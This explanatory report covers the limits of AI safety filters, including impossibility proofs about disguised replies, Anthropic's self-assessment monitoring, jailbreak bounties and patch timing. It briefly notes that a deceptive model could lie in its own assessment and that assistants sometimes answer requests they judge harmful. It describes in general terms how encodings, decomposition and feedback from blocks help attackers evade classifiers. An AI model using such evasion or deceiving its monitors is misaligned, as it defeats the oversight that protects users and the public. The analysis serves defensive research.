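Their first result is about computer code. Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, implies that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour is of a given kind, except in trivial cases, such as when all programs behave that way. A filter that has to decide whether code does something forbidden therefore can't be right about all possible code.

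The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines. They point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice anyway. But antivirus software is useful despite the same limit, and a filter could be wrong about some programs and still be right about nearly all the ones people submit.

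The second result covers replies of limited length, so it doesn't depend on unlimited memory. It rests on three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation to its reply that a user describes.
- The user may know how to reverse a transformation that the filter doesn't know about.
- A transformed text counts as forbidden whenever its recipient can recover a forbidden text from it.

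Under these assumptions, the filter must either permit every reply or permit none. Suppose there are only four possible replies, A, B, C and D, and only D is forbidden. The user may have told the model to swap A and D. The filter then can't distinguish an A that means A from an A that means D, so it has to block A. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so the filter has to block every reply. It can avoid blocking everything only by permitting D as well.

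The argument assumes the filter must rule out every possible arrangement between the user and the model. A practical filter can use probabilities instead. If only one user in a million would arrange such a swap, a reply of A is almost certainly harmless, so the filter can let it through. The theorem doesn't give the probability that a disguise will succeed or the effort it would take.

The impossibility result also covers only filters that read the reply alone. The user has to describe the transformation somewhere, and an exchange classifier can read that description. Glukhov and colleagues say they have no matching impossibility result for filters on requests, but if the description includes a program, the difficulty in their first result applies to those filters too.

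The first of the three assumptions is also demanding. Claude Opus 4's scores under disguise suggest that the model fell far short of it, since a model that applied transformations perfectly wouldn't lose accuracy. Glukhov and colleagues accept that language models make such mistakes, but argue that a model with a tool for running code could meet the assumption. These tools are now common, which is another reason to measure again how much accuracy current systems lose under disguise.

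Operators could avoid the second result by judging form instead of meaning, for example by allowing only replies from an approved list, but that would make an assistant much less useful. Even then, someone who knew how permitted pieces fit together could build something forbidden from them, as in the decomposition attacks described earlier. This argument therefore applies more to experts than to novices. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

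*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that filters with limited computing power face significant computational barriers to filtering both requests and replies. The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, which are that certain problems take far more computation than anyone can carry out, such as telling well-encrypted text from random characters without the key.

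The capability gap is hard to remove by training partly because the filter has limited computing power. If working out a text's meaning takes more computation than the filter can do, it may be unable to tell a harmful text from a harmless one. More training examples won't help unless they reveal a shortcut. Without one, the filter needs more computing power or information that the text doesn't contain.

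A barrier of this kind shows that a filter can't catch some cases, but it doesn't show how often people produce them. Operators need experiments to find out how many hours an attacker would need and how good the answers would be. The red-teamers who tested Anthropic's systems typically needed tens of hours for each serious bypass.

The paper argues against separating the system that thinks from the system that judges when the judge has only black-box access, meaning it can't look inside the model. A linear probe and a model that judges its own conversations both have more access than that. The result therefore supports giving some of the judging to the protected model.

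### Should the protected model judge its own conversations?

A model that usefully answers a disguised request must have worked out at least part of what the disguise concealed. Anthropic's self-assessment relies on this, and it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged. Each assessment includes a verdict, a priority score, the kind of harm involved, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

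凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese press account of Anthropic's post, gives more detail. The assessments add less than 2% to the computation needed to run Claude. Anthropic first trained Claude on example assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had read the full safety rules. This step trained Claude to produce only the text of the assessment, so that it didn't also learn to imitate harmful requests. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for getting the format, the verdict, two levels of category and the refusal status right, and for giving a priority close to the stronger model's.

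When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, Claude still flagged nearly as many of those cases. This suggests that it was using its general understanding of harm rather than a learned list of categories. But recall depended heavily on model size, rising from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest at a 1% false-positive rate. (The last figure is higher than Fable 5's 78%, so the two tests probably used different conversations.) A company that runs a small model would gain little from asking it to assess itself.

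#### Why Anthropic doesn't use it to block requests

Self-assessment works much less well when attackers can tell that it has triggered. According to 凤凰网, using it to block attacks in real time cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, so roughly two thirds of the attacks that would have worked still did. A blocked attacker learns which wording triggered the block and can try another. The 78% figure comes from conversations whose participants got no such feedback.

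Anthropic therefore runs the assessments in the background. Each night, the system groups the day's flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-risk flags go to the safety team. In one investigation, the method found that a single business customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, it helped uncover a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams.

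Grouping the flags gives the system several chances to catch the same person. If each of five harmful conversations had an independent 78% chance of being flagged, all five would escape only 0.05% of the time. But if the person used the same disguise in all five, and it was one that Claude misses, none would be flagged. False alarms also add up. At a false flag rate of 1%, a company with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 100 false flags a day, so reviewers need to compare the number of flags with the amount of traffic.

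#### The same model and the same mistake

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a model reviewing its own conversation has been exposed to whatever misled it. Small moderation models often lack the reasoning ability to understand a disguise, but the persona or story that persuaded the main model hasn't influenced them. Asking the main model to review the conversation assumes that it can set that framing aside.

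How serious this is depends on why the disguise worked. If an external classifier missed the request because it couldn't interpret the disguise, self-assessment should help a great deal, because Claude has already interpreted it. If Claude accepted a false explanation, it may well accept it again when assessing itself. A model may also recognise harm and help anyway. In CeSIA's test, assistants sometimes answered requests that they themselves classified as harmful, and an assessment after the reply could catch those.

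The fall from 79% to 54% doesn't show which case is most common, because persistent attackers may be exploiting any of them. But Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, which is direct evidence that it makes different errors from those methods, at least on real traffic.

Anthropic trained Claude's self-assessment by rewarding agreement with Mythos Preview, so Claude probably misses some of the same things. The comparison with a stronger classifier won't reveal those misses if that classifier overlooks them too. Self-assessment also protects poorly against a model that deceives its users, since such a model could lie in the assessment.

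O'Shei expects operators to keep both self-assessment and independent controls that the model's reasoning can't override. Anthropic similarly leaves blocking to separate safeguards. Business Today reports that the company admits the assessments can miss harmful activity, especially when someone deliberately tries to evade them.

### Finding a bypass and closing it

Even if some disguises will always get through, an operator can make them hard to find and keep them from working for long. Anthropic's safeguards report from May 2025 takes this approach. The company expected that people without expert knowledge would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, so it focused on attackers who need a jailbreak that keeps working.

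The plan adds several defences to the real-time classifiers. More powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards, when delay and computing use matter less. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys, and it vets customers who need access without the classifiers. A bounty programme pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. For 50 hours of work, the top payment is $520 an hour, which gives a skilled person a reason to report a bypass instead of selling it.

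When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days. A more fundamental weakness may need a new kind of defence, which takes weeks or months. The company bases its response on how widely known the jailbreak is, how much of the model's ability the jailbreak preserves, what a fix would require and how the fix would affect legitimate users.

Patching jailbreaks quickly does little unless they are also detected quickly. Suppose an attacker needs help for 60 days, and each jailbreak takes 50 hours to find. If Anthropic notices a jailbreak after 5 days and fixes it in another 7, it lasts 12 days, so the attacker needs five jailbreaks, or 250 hours of work. But if Anthropic takes 53 days to notice, one jailbreak lasts the whole 60 days, even though the fix still takes only a week. Anthropic planned to test its detection by running the monitoring classifiers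 on the bounty participants' conversations.

The 50 hours in this example come from the public challenge. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each took an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50. Even with a jailbreak that had worked on seven questions, the last one took at least three more hours. Participants also got feedback from the grader, and needed at least 40 rounds of it for the sixth question. A real attacker would have no grader, and might not know whether an answer was correct.

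However, those people attacked earlier classifiers. The versions Anthropic deployed were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms, so Anthropic warns that they may have been easier to beat. It also expected attackers to adapt as classifiers became common. The hours are a rough indication of the skill and time a universal jailbreak took in early 2025.

Each patch that makes a classifier stricter also blocks a little more legitimate use. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the dispute over Claude Fable 5, for example, interrupts routine programming more often. A patch that targets only the form of one jailbreak may also fail against the next disguise that exploits the same weakness, so defenders should test a fix on new variations as well as on the reported jailbreak.

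When one layer gets worse, others can make up for it, as they did in SecureBio's test of an early GPT-6.2 Astra. But Anthropic acknowledges that its plan gives less protection against some threats, including weapons it didn't focus on and projects that need only a little help from a model. An expert who is missing one answer can get it before any monitor raises an alert, and a patch ten days later would be too late to prevent that.
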